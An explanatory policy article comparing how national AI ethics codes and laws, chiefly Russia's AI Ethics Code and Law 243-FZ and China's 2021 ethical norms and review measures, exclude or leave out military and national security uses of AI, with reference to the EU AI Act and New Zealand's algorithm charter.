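# How national AI ethics codes exempt military and security applications

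## What AI ethics codes are and how they limit their own reach

An AI ethics code sets out principles from a state or state-backed body for people who build and use artificial intelligence (AI). These usually include fairness, privacy, transparency and human control. The codes are not legally binding. Most national codes exclude military and security uses of AI, as do most later AI laws. The principles therefore do not cover software that proposes targets for air strikes, and often do not cover software that picks out residents for an intelligence service to watch.

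### Codes, laws and directives

Ethics codes are a form of soft law, which *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) defines as "measures, guidelines or processes that shape behaviour without strict legal mandates or enforcement". It defines hard law as formal rules with legal force. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI over two decades, about 90% of them from 2016 to 2019, according to *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues, 2021). About a quarter were statements of principles, and only about 4% were professional guidelines or codes of conduct. Titles are an unreliable guide to what a document does, since Russia's "code", China's "norms" and New Zealand's "charter" all do roughly the same job.

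The codes differ more in who issued them than in their titles. A state committee of specialists published China's norms. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that the text specifies no means of enforcement or punishments. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* reported that an industry group, the AI Alliance, signed the Russian code with several other organisations. The plan was to make it part of a federal AI project. In New Zealand, government agencies sign the charter themselves.

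When a legislature passes a binding AI law, companies and public bodies must obey it whether or not they have agreed to it, and a regulator or court can act against those that break it. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the European Union (EU) chose binding rules in its AI Act, in force since August 2024.

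An internal defence directive is an order from a defence ministry to its own staff. It binds soldiers and officials through the chain of command and can be far more detailed than an ethics code. But an outsider usually cannot go to court over a breach, and the ministry can rewrite the order without asking parliament. A well-known example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli and Afina, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), point out that such controls vary in strength from state to state, and that states harmonise them only as far as that brings a military advantage, for instance within an alliance.

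### What a scope clause does

Every code and law has to specify what it covers. The sentence or article that does this is called the scope clause, and it can define coverage by the kind of system, how the system is used, or who uses it.

Suppose a country publishes a code with a single principle, that a person should always be able to override an AI system. Its scope clause reads, "This code applies to AI systems." A company there sells software that spots vehicles in aerial photographs to the roads authority and the army. Under the code, both should keep someone on hand who can overrule the software. The drafters then add three words to the clause, so that it reads, "This code applies to AI systems for civilian use." The principle is unchanged, but it no longer applies to the army's use of the software.

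The drafters could instead have limited the code to companies, which would exclude the army as a user but still cover the firms that sell to it. By contrast, *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed or used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation does the work, so a private contractor on a military project is exempt along with the army.

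EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, summarises the excluded systems as those "designed exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. But the article itself bases the exclusion on how someone markets a system, puts it into service or uses it, so a system designed only for traffic can still be excluded.

### Military, defence, national security and public security

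Writers on AI policy often run these terms together, and so do some of the people who draft the rules.

*Military* refers to the armed forces and their operations. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), concludes that the term has no universal definition. In some countries soldiers do little besides fight wars. In others they also guard borders, help the police, fight organised crime or carry medical supplies to rural areas. The study sorts military operations into armed conflict, other operations that need force (such as counter-piracy), support for national security, and assistance such as search and rescue, and acknowledges that these groups overlap. It also counts an army's finance and recruitment software as part of the military domain, although large companies use much the same programs.

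While Slovenia chaired the council of EU governments in 2021, its compromise text for the AI Act tied "military purposes" to activities under the defence policy of a member state or of the Union, and mentioned the use of lethal force separately. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that the justification gave no accurate guidance on how to apply the military exemption.

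*Defence* is a broader term than *military*. The UNIDIR study distinguishes military organisations (the army, navy and air force) from the defence organisations that oversee and support them, such as a ministry of defence. Arms makers and government weapons laboratories also do defence work, though they employ few soldiers.

*National security* concerns threats to the state itself, and the people who deal with them need not be military. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice linked the term to "protecting the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", and gave terrorism as an example. *Public security* means keeping people safe from ordinary crime and disorder, and law enforcement is the part of it that the police handle. But EU law defines public security in nearly the same terms as national security, as Plixavra Vogiatzoglou shows in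 Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). One EU regulation, for example, requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat affecting one of the fundamental interests of society". The court distinguishes a threat to national security by its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances, whereas it treats the risk to public security as general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction in advance, when a company is putting a system on the market, which seems a fair objection.

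The wording of these exclusions matters a great deal for a domestic intelligence service, which looks for terrorists, spies and violent extremists at home. It does not fight wars, and in many countries its officers are civilians. A clause that excludes only military uses does not, on its plain wording, exclude a program that ranks telephone records to suggest whom the service should watch, but a clause that also excludes national security does.

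The answer can change again if the service shares the program with the police. Recital 24 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph reproduced on the website of the German data-protection firm DATUREX GmbH, separates "civilian or law enforcement purposes" from military, defence and national security purposes. A system that serves both an intelligence agency and the police therefore has to meet the Act's requirements, according to Verfassungsblog. Vogiatzoglou adds that national security agencies increasingly work with law enforcement and private bodies, which makes the institutions, as well as the definitions, harder to tell apart.

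### Four ways to treat military AI

A state can exclude military AI expressly, as Russia does by limiting its *AI Ethics Code* (2023) to systems used "exclusively for civil (nonmilitary) purposes", and as the EU does in binding law. It can also leave the subject out. AGORA's English text of China's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for example, contains no reference to the armed forces. A state can also write separate rules for defence, sometimes in combination with an exclusion. The United States excludes defence from its rules for civilian agencies and regulates it through defence principles and directives. Finally, a state can include the armed forces in its general code, as New Zealand has done.

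New Zealand's government released its algorithm charter, a set of commitments on how agencies use algorithms, in July 2020. The signatories listed in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* include the New Zealand Defence Force and the police. They do not include any intelligence agency or the Ministry of Defence, which is separate from the Defence Force. So the charter covers military and law enforcement users but leaves out the main national security ones. Each agency that signs rates the risk of its own algorithms and applies the commitments accordingly. The New Zealand Defence Force (2024) said in reply to an information request that it formally adopted an approach in line with the government's algorithm impact assessment only in 2023, about three years after the charter's release.

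### Systems and laws at the edge of the codes

Much military AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The UNIDIR study, for example, describes armed forces adapting civilian transport and inventory software to route supply convoys and allocate spare parts. An exemption that depends on purpose requires classifying such a system as either civilian or military, even though the same program may be both.

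A decision-support system recommends, ranks or predicts, while a person formally decides. Wavell Room, a website on military affairs, describes such systems in war as computerised tools that use AI to display, synthesise or analyse data and sometimes to make recommendations or predictions. Their uses include target analysis and mission planning, so a person may approve a strike that software proposed. That approval does not show how much the person actually decided.

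An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. ICRC (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the US directive quoted in Sari (2026) use nearly the same wording. Autonomous weapons and military AI only partly overlap. Some air-defence systems are autonomous weapons but generally run on simple rule-based software, as the ICRC notes elsewhere. A decision-support system that supplies information to a weapon does not make the weapon autonomous if a human makes the decision. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them.

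Autonomous weapons have nonetheless taken up most of the diplomatic effort. In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on treaty negotiations and instead asked a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, whose legal status is still undecided, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

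International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and to take care to spare civilians (precaution). The ICRC holds that this law applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI, and adds in a submission to the UN that the duty to comply rests on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself. Because the law governs armed conflict, it offers little protection to people whose telephone records an intelligence service ranks in peacetime.

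Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Australia, for example, commits to these Article 36 reviews for all new means and methods of warfare (Devitt and Copeland, 2021). AI makes the reviews harder because a system's behaviour may change with new data, so the UNIDIR study calls for repeated reviews over a system's life.

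### The governance gap and the meaning of the wording

Whether these exemptions matter depends partly on what other rules apply to the exempted systems. A governance gap is a use of AI not covered by any rule that is both specific enough to guide conduct and enforceable by outsiders. A ministry's directive may tell an officer exactly what to do and still leave a gap, because nobody outside the ministry can enforce it. A voluntary ethics code can't be enforced from outside either, so deleting its military exemption would not by itself close the gap.

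An express military exclusion does not reliably reveal a state's priorities. It might mean that the government wants a free hand with military AI, or equally that the drafters knew they had no authority over the armed forces. Abramova and colleagues describe a Brookings Institution study of the signals that national AI strategies send, some of which are deliberately false. For example, a government might announce AI for public services while intending it for warfare. A scope clause could also mislead, and the text alone will rarely show whether it does.

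## Russia: an express limit to civilian uses

Russia's AI Ethics Code exempts military AI in a single sentence near the top. Without that sentence, a later clause would forbid signatories to build weapons that use AI. The AI law that Russia passed in 2026 also excludes most military AI, but less directly, largely because of the size and type of model it covers.

### How the code came about

The AI Alliance, whose founders include Sberbank and Yandex, drafted the code with the government's Analytical Centre and the Ministry of Economic Development. None of the three has authority over the armed forces. The Civic Chamber (a consultative body) and the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) discussed the text, and the first companies signed it in October 2021 at a forum on AI ethics.

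About 30 organisations had joined by the end of that year, according to the *AI Ethics Code* website. The total passed 200 in 2023 and 400 in 2024, and then 423 organisations joined at a single technology congress. By April 2026 there were 1,294 signatories, including some from Belarus and Africa. Joining probably doesn't demand much, since hundreds of organisations could sign on one occasion, and the text of the code also suggests this.

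Joining is voluntary. An organisation applies to a commission, which keeps a public register of participants. The organisation then appoints an AI ethics officer, preferably at once and otherwise within two months, and may also set up its own ethics commission. Others may take membership into account when they give support to or do business with an organisation, which is a mild incentive to join. But the code contains no penalty for breaking its rules and no procedure for expelling anyone. A member of the public who sees an unethical use of AI can write to the commission and get a reply. The official English text still leaves blank the name of the body that administers the commission.

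Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, chairs the commission. Its other members come mostly from technology and telecoms companies, universities, medicine and the law. One works for the government's Analytical Centre, and none comes from the Defence Ministry or a security service. The commission has issued recommendations on self-driving cars and the transparency of algorithms, and its working groups cover areas such as medicine, education and justice. One working group includes a representative of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, which makes nuclear warheads and runs power stations. Such an organisation can follow the code in its civilian work and ignore it in its weapons work without breaching it.

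### The scope sentence

The code covers ethical aspects of creating, integrating and using AI that national legislation, international rules and technical regulations do not already govern. Its recommendations apply only to AI systems "used exclusively for civil (nonmilitary) purposes".

Under the second sentence, whether the code applies depends on how someone uses the system. The code's website has slightly different wording, under which the code "applies only to civil developments". Suppose a company develops a drone for surveying farmland and the army buys some to look for enemy vehicles. The text of the code exempts the army's use because it is military, but the website's version might still cover the drone because it is a civil development. The code itself is presumably the better guide.

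The word "exclusively" narrows the scope of the Russian code, whereas in the EU's AI Act it narrows the exemption. Read literally, the Russian sentence would leave out a route-planning program used by both a parcel company and the army, even when it is planning parcel deliveries. The drafters probably did not want this, but they included no rule for mixed use.

The bracketed word explains "civil" only as "nonmilitary", and the sentence doesn't mention state security, intelligence or policing. On its plain wording, then, the code has a military exemption but no national security exemption.

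### What the code would forbid without it

Clause 2.4 of the *AI Ethics Code*, headed "No harm", has two parts. Under the first, signatories should not allow the use of AI to harm human life or health, property or the environment. The second, stricter part prohibits any use, including design, development and testing, of a system "capable of purposefully causing harm" to any of these.

Without the scope sentence, a company that builds a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it) would breach clause 2.4 at the design stage. The test is what the system is capable of, so it would make no difference that the weapon had passed an Article 36 review or that its users planned to attack only enemy soldiers.

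A program that ranks possible targets for an officer is a harder case. Its makers could argue that it lacks the capability the second part prohibits, because it doesn't injure anyone by itself. The first part would probably still cover it, since the officer uses the ranking to carry out an attack.

Under clause 3.2, signatories should not transfer "the right to responsible moral choice" to AI systems or delegate responsibility for the consequences of decisions to them, and a person or organisation must always answer for what a system does. Whether this rules out autonomous weapons depends on where one thinks the moral choice takes place. A defender of such weapons would say that the commander makes the choice by activating the weapon in a particular place for a limited time, and remains responsible for the result. A critic would reply that nobody has made a choice about the particular person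 the weapon hits. If the first view is right, an autonomous weapon could comply with clause 3.2, though it would still fail clause 2.4.

Clause 3.1 would add practical requirements that signatories ensure human supervision of any AI system, for instance by recording significant human decisions, and that people be able to cancel a system's decisions "where it is reasonably applicable". Armed forces could accept these requirements, and many claim to do something similar already.

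The second scope sentence rules out an argument that the first allows. The two overlap to some extent, because the first excludes anything that international rules already regulate, and international humanitarian law regulates weapons. But humanitarian law regulates how soldiers may use force and does not ban AI systems that are capable of harm. Under the first sentence alone, a signatory could therefore say that the ethical question was still open and that the code applied to it.

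The two bodies of rules also conflict. Humanitarian law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants, within limits, but Clause 2.4 has no exception for lawful force or even for self-defence. The drafters therefore had to either qualify the ban on harmful AI or exempt the army, and they exempted the army. New Zealand's algorithm charter, which the country's Defence Force has signed, contains no such ban.

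Since the code is voluntary, a weapons maker could have declined to sign a version without the sentence limiting it to civilian uses. But signing that version would have been awkward for a firm with military contracts.

### Police and security services under the code

Russia uses a great deal of AI for policing, so it matters that the code exempts only military uses. *Russia* (2026), a country report from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, says the country has one million surveillance cameras, about a third of them with facial recognition. The software compares a person's features with database records and alerts the authorities to a match, and police officers make the legal identification. The Moscow metro runs a separate system called Sfera, which the authorities have used to flag and detain people, including journalists. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European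 Court of Human Rights found live facial recognition of this kind highly intrusive.

None of this is military, so the code's recommendations cover it as written. Under clause 1.4, signatories should check that systems for classifying people do not involve intentional discrimination, including on the basis of political views. Clause 2.5 encourages them to tell people that they are dealing with AI where it affects human rights.

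In practice this protects people very little. The code does not bind a police force that has not joined it. The first sentence on the code's scope also gives precedence to national legislation. Russia has laws on the police and on personal data, but according to the Oxford report, legislators wrote none of the laws governing criminal procedure with AI specifically in mind. The police also have their own code of ethics, which does not specifically regulate AI.

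### From the March draft to Law 243-FZ

A binding law could have changed this, and the first version came close to doing so for the police. The Russian government published a broad AI bill on 18 March 2026. According to a law firm's briefing, *Закон об ИИ в России* ("The AI law in Russia"), it covered people and companies that develop, deploy or use AI in Russia, along with public authorities acting within their powers. Developers would have had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, and operators to record incidents and suspend any system that threatened life, health or state security. Citizens could have demanded an explanation of an automated decision that affected their rights and a review involving a human, and could have challenged decisions that public authorities made with the help of AI.

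The bill generally did not apply to the use of AI for defence and state security. This exclusion was wider than the ethics code's because it covered national security as well as military uses. Under the bill, a resident could have asked for an explanation if a bank's software refused them a loan, but not if the security service's software identified them as a suspected extremist. Ordinary policing did not clearly fall within either exclusion, so the new rights might have applied to it.

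The bill would also have given the Federal Security Service (FSB) a role in regulating other organizations' AI. The FSB and the federal agency for technical and export control would have set the security requirements for "trusted" models, the only ones allowed in state information systems.

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation criticised this version for contradicting the Civil Code and undermining copyright, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Denuo. Denuo lists what was then removed, including the trusted models and the provisions on liability. A shorter bill reached the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June. The Duma passed it on 8 July, the upper house approved it on 17 July, and the president signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ. The main provisions of the 13-article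 law took effect on 1 September 2026, and others, including the duties of developers, follow on 1 March 2027.

Lawyers disagree about what happened to the March bill. Denuo treats it as the original version of the law that passed. Another law firm's briefing, Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), cites it as a separate bill that is still being worked on. If Firm.One is right, the exclusion of defence and state security could still become law. In October, Российская газета's *Закон для нейросети* (2026) reported that the digital ministry was preparing six resolutions to fill in the details of Law 243-FZ, and that an expert draft of another law, on the safe use of AI systems, had appeared.

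### How far the new law reaches

Law 243-FZ applies only to "large fundamental models". These are models that have at least one billion parameters (adjustable numbers learned in training), suit many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software, and perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a human's or better. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, give YandexGPT, GigaChat and ChatGPT as examples and conclude that a model must meet all the criteria to fall within the law.

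The law leaves out most of the AI that people worry about in war. Denuo notes that it does not cover computer vision, traditional machine learning or highly specialised systems. A program that recognises tanks in a drone's video feed does one task and usually has far fewer than a billion parameters. The law does not cover it, or a program that recognises weeds in a field. The facial recognition in Moscow's cameras is also specialised. Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) cites an estimate that large fundamental models make up about 17.2% of the global AI market.

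A language model that staff officers use to summarise intelligence reports could well meet the definition, but the law would impose few duties on the army. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the specific duties, such as security measures and technical documentation, fall only on developers of "sovereign" and "national" models. These are two official categories for models under Russian control, which qualify for state support. *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ для энтузиастов* (2026), an article on a Russian site for Linux users, adds that nobody needs to register a model or get a permit under the law to run it privately. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko stressed in a television interview that the law introduces no bans, as Миронов (2026) reported for the broadcaster Vesti.

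The government can, however, decide where only sovereign or national models may operate. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of the "sensitive" areas the drafters had in mind. If the government extended this restriction to the Defence Ministry's systems, it would regulate whose models the ministry may use, but not what the ministry does with them.

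The law handles state security differently from the March bill, which used an exclusion. According to the Oxford report, the law allows separate federal laws or presidential acts to set special rules for the use of AI in areas such as state security, public order, road safety and counter-terrorism. These areas also include "operational investigative activities", the Russian legal term for covert work such as surveillance by the police and security services.

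An exclusion takes a system out of the law from the start, while a provision for special rules keeps it under the general law until someone issues rules that may differ. Because this general law is so thin, the distinction may matter little for now, but it affects who decides later. A presidential act needs no vote in parliament, so the president could set the terms for the FSB's use of AI without a public debate.

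The Oxford list does not mention defence, but this does not show that the law leaves it out, because the list begins with "such as" and comes from a study of criminal justice, which had little reason to mention the army. The March bill put defence and state security side by side, and the final law may do the same. The briefings by Denuo and Pepeliaev Group mention no military exemption either, but they were written for companies interested in labelling and copyright. I think the law treats defence the same way as state security, whatever its wording, but I am inferring this from the March bill.

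### What Russia publishes on military AI

Russia has separate documents for military AI, but the publicly available material on it is much less detailed than the civilian material. The president set out the national AI strategy in a decree of October 2019, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* ("On the development of artificial intelligence in the Russian Federation"). The decree's opening aims are faster development of AI, scientific research, and better access to information and computing power, and do not include defence. The strategy's safety principle prohibits using AI to deliberately harm citizens and organisations, similar to clause 2.4 of the later ethics code. The president continues to approve the strategy under Law 243-FZ.

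In 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted its own concept for how the armed forces develop and use weapons with AI, which makes Russia a partial example of the American approach as well. As with other internal defence documents, outsiders cannot enforce the concept, and the ethics commission has no role in overseeing it.

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law applies fully to them and is sufficient without a new treaty, and it has voted accordingly. It accepts that humans should keep control over such weapons, but wants each state to decide how. This position is compatible with Russia's AI ethics code only because the code is limited to civilian uses. A company that joins the code promises not to design a system capable of purposeful harm, but the army may use such a system wherever humanitarian law allows.

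## China: ethical norms that do not mention the military

Unlike Russia's code, China's main AI ethics code has no sentence limiting it to civilian uses. Its scope clause is broad enough to include the armed forces, which the code never mentions. Whether the code applies to military AI therefore depends less on its text than on who issued it and who commands the army.

### What the 2021 norms cover

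A state committee of AI governance specialists published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. According to CSET, the drafters took account of public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The committee also explains the norms and guides their implementation. Companies, universities and government departments may write more detailed norms based on these. No article sets a penalty or assigns anyone to check compliance.

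Article 2 applies the norms to individuals, legal persons (companies and other bodies that can hold rights and duties) and other organisations that take part in the management, research and development, supply or use of AI. Management means planning, making policy and rules, allocating resources and supervising. Research and development covers basic science as well as products. Supply means producing, operating and selling AI, and use includes buying it.

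Military work fits these definitions. An official who sets the budget for drone software allocates resources, the firm that writes the software does research and development, and the unit that orders it is a user. Some of the management articles make sense only for officials. Article 7, for example, prohibits the improper use of power to infringe people's legal rights. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, nevertheless classifies the norms as applying mainly to the private sector.

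Article 3 sets out six principles: human well-being, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. Ethical literacy means learning about AI ethics and neither exaggerating nor playing down the risks. Another 18 articles turn the principles into requirements for the four activities.

The words "military", "weapon", "war" and "defence" do not appear anywhere in AGORA's English text of the 25 articles. National security is mentioned once, in Article 20, which forbids using AI to endanger it. The norms do not exempt the intelligence services or address state surveillance.

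AGORA's version requires AI to always be under "meaningful human control", an expression that diplomats and campaigners use in debates about autonomous weapons. CSET's translation of the same article has only "human control", so the military association may come from the translator.

If the norms did apply to the army, it could comply with most of them easily. Article 15 tells suppliers to avoid injuries from defective products, which would not cover injuries from a missile that works as intended. Article 19 asks users to avoid unintentionally damaging other people's rights, and armies already claim to do this. Article 3 would be harder to follow because it gives people the right to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, which an enemy soldier can't do.

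The norms contain nothing like the Russian code's ban on harmful systems, so China's drafters did not need to exempt the military. They may also never have considered the army, because a committee of this kind had no authority over it.

### How the law sets the armed forces apart

China's armed forces take orders from the Central Military Commission, which the leader of the Communist Party chairs. The civilian ministries belong to the State Council, China's cabinet. China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense* gives the two bodies separate powers and a few shared tasks, such as conscription and border defence. An ordinary ministry therefore has no obvious authority to issue rules for the armed forces on its own.

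The national legislature, by contrast, can pass laws that cover everyone, but in two laws that matter for AI it left military rules to the Central Military Commission. The Cybersecurity Law applies to all networks in mainland China, but under Article 79, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), "The Central Military Commission shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks." Under Article 54 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), military data measures are "separately formulated by the Central Military Commission in accordance with this Law".

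The final words make the data clause slightly stricter, because they require the commission's rules on military data to follow the general law. The Cybersecurity Law sets no such condition for military networks. I think the difference matters little, because neither law names an outside body that could check the commission's rules.

Both clauses are also narrower than a general military exemption for AI. For a program that finds artillery in satellite images, the commission decides how the army protects the servers that run it and the images that trained it, but neither clause covers whether the program may choose a target or how long an officer must spend on its suggestions before approving a strike. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving "AI ethical norms" but does not specify whether these include norms for the army.

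The clauses on the Central Military Commission do not exempt the police or the intelligence services, and the two laws require others to help them. Network operators must give technical support to public security and national security agencies, and an organisation that refuses to hand over data can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000). The agencies must first complete "strict approval formalities", which the Data Security Law does not describe. State bodies also have duties under that law, such as collecting only the data they need for their statutory tasks. If they neglect data security, the individuals responsible face sanctions.

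So a Chinese intelligence service that ranks residents' telephone records is in a different legal position from the army. General data law applies to the service, and so do the 2021 norms as worded, but the law also gives the service considerable powers.

### Rules on generative AI and ethics reviews

China's later AI rules contain no clause like Article 79. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI hardly need one, because they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a language model that the army runs for its own staff, just as they don't cover one that a bank runs for its own staff. The older rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media similarly focus on companies that provide internet information services, according to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun.

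The rules on ethics reviews are harder to classify because they apply to research and development, whether or not a product reaches the public. Ten bodies issued the general version in September 2023, including the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) provides an English text.

Under these measures, an organisation that does sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee of at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. The committee assesses whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given the benefits, and two thirds of the members present must approve it. For seven kinds of research, a separate panel of at least five experts then reviews the decision. One of these is the development of highly autonomous decision-making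 systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health, a description that would fit autonomous weapons well.

The measures might apply to the army's own laboratories, since a military body is among the issuers and the text contains no military exemption. But they give no military body a part in supervising reviews. Local authorities and State Council ministries organise the expert panels, and the science ministry interprets the rules. The only provision on national security and state secrets is a general instruction to handle such matters properly and lawfully. The commission's committee may have signed so that military laboratories would follow the same principles under its own supervision, but the measures do not contain such an arrangement.

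Separate measures for AI followed. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the August 2025 draft, which lists eleven issuing bodies, none of them military. Ten government departments issued the final version, which the industry ministry announced on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The Chinese text reproduced by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics does not mention the armed forces, weapons or defence.

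The final measures apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) likens the procedure to official approval. Researchers must submit their plans, data sources and risk assessments before starting. Reviewers generally decide within 30 days and can later suspend a project if its risks change.

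Unlike the 2021 norms, these measures carry penalties. The draft referred to the law on scientific and technological progress and, in general terms, to other laws. The final version also names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The first two leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, so some of the penalties might not apply to a military laboratory even if it came under the measures.

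Suppose a university laboratory writes software that lets a group of drones search collapsed buildings for survivors, and the army then orders a version that finds and attacks enemy vehicles. The 2026 measures do not exempt the second project. They cover universities, and the work creates obvious risks to life, so the university's ethics committee should review both versions. An expert panel should probably reconsider the second, because the draft lists highly autonomous systems of this kind among the cases for reconsideration.

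Once the army receives the software, the commission's rules govern the network it runs on and the data it collects. The ethics committee could still follow up on the research, but it would have no clear right to find out how soldiers use the result. The project would also very likely be secret, and committee members may not disclose state secrets, so the public would not learn whether the review had taken place or what the committee had concluded.

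Many suppliers could be in this position. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) examines China's rapid push to build AI into its military modernisation. Their institution, CSET, has also studied thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. But the PLA does not appear to have published its own AI ethics code.

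Civilian guidance has become more detailed. In May 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the guidelines cover topics such as emotional dependence on AI and the quality of recommended content, and include the principle that humans should keep the ability to intervene and correct. An army could apply that principle, but the guidelines are voluntary and the drafters seem to have had consumers and businesses in mind.

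### The December 2021 paper on military AI

China has addressed military AI more directly in its diplomacy. In December 2021, less than three months after the ethical norms came out, it submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the UN weapons talks. In it, China calls on countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries should make efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. It also calls on countries to regulate military AI by category and level of risk, train operators, and avoid using technologies prematurely where the consequences could be serious.

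Like the civilian norms, the military paper makes humans ultimately responsible, asks researchers to restrain themselves, and provides for suspending a system at any time. It has no real equivalent of the civilian principles on fairness and personal privacy, though it asks countries to guarantee data security.

The paper also asks countries to "observe national or regional ethical norms" when they develop, deploy and use weapon systems. It does not identify these norms. For China, the natural candidate is the 2021 code, whose first principle says in almost the same words that people who work on AI should abide by national and regional ethical norms. The code does not mention weapons, so a Chinese weapons designer who consulted it on the paper's advice would be referred back to national norms without any guidance specific to weapons.

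The phrase also lets each country set its own standard, so the same use of an autonomous drone could breach one army's national norms and comply with another's. A country with no such norms would have none to follow. The paper does set a common minimum, though, by asking countries in the next sentence to ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law. The phrase might also refer to unpublished internal Chinese military rules, in which case outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

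### The November 2022 paper on ethical governance

China submitted a second paper to the same talks in November 2022. AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) reproduces its main points. These begin with the 2021 paper's call for parties to observe national or regional ethical norms, followed by recommendations "in this connection". The recommendations were an opportunity to explain what such norms should require of weapons.

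The recommendations say that governments should require researchers to improve their data and prevent bias. Governments should also monitor the quality of AI products and services, prepare compensation measures, make it easier for people to withdraw consent to the use of their data, and educate the public. Apart from the title of the 2021 paper, the recommendations do not mention military uses.

A few of the norms would still be useful in an army. Examples are the requirements that people who use AI understand its limits and have the necessary training, and that AI always remain under human control. But the advice on withdrawing consent would be hard to apply in artillery operations. Governments are also advised to build ethical systems suited to their own national conditions, which again leaves the content to each country.

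### How much the papers restrict

The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the first paper "gibberish". It mainly criticized the paper for not restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. It quoted the analyst Megha Pardhi, who thought China wanted to look like a responsible state and might also fear it could not catch up with its rivals.

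The complaint seems to me mostly right but overstated. A requirement that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time would, if a state took it seriously, exclude a drone that nobody can recall after launch. The trouble is that the paper asks only for "efforts" towards this, and it does not define human control, so a state could treat a commander's off switch as enough, even if the weapon picks every target. The paper is also a set of proposals to all countries, and it does not commit the PLA to anything in particular. (The article was wrong to add that the United States had no rules on such weapons, since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012.)

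China argues in the 2021 paper that regulating military AI would build trust between states, help prevent an arms race and reduce humanitarian concerns. It also argues that because AI is dual-use, countries should not stretch the idea of national security to block others' access to technology, and it asks developed countries to help developing ones govern AI. On this view, leaving ethical norms to each country may make states more willing to join talks, because other governments cannot impose their ethics on them. That argument has some force as diplomacy, but it does little to clarify what a Chinese officer may do with a targeting program.

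### Chinese military and academic writing

Chinese writers have discussed the ethics of military AI more than the official norms suggest. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) map the domestic debate using official, military and academic sources, and they call the study the first systematic one of its kind. They identify three principles in the debate and conclude that Chinese writers do not reject ethics in war.

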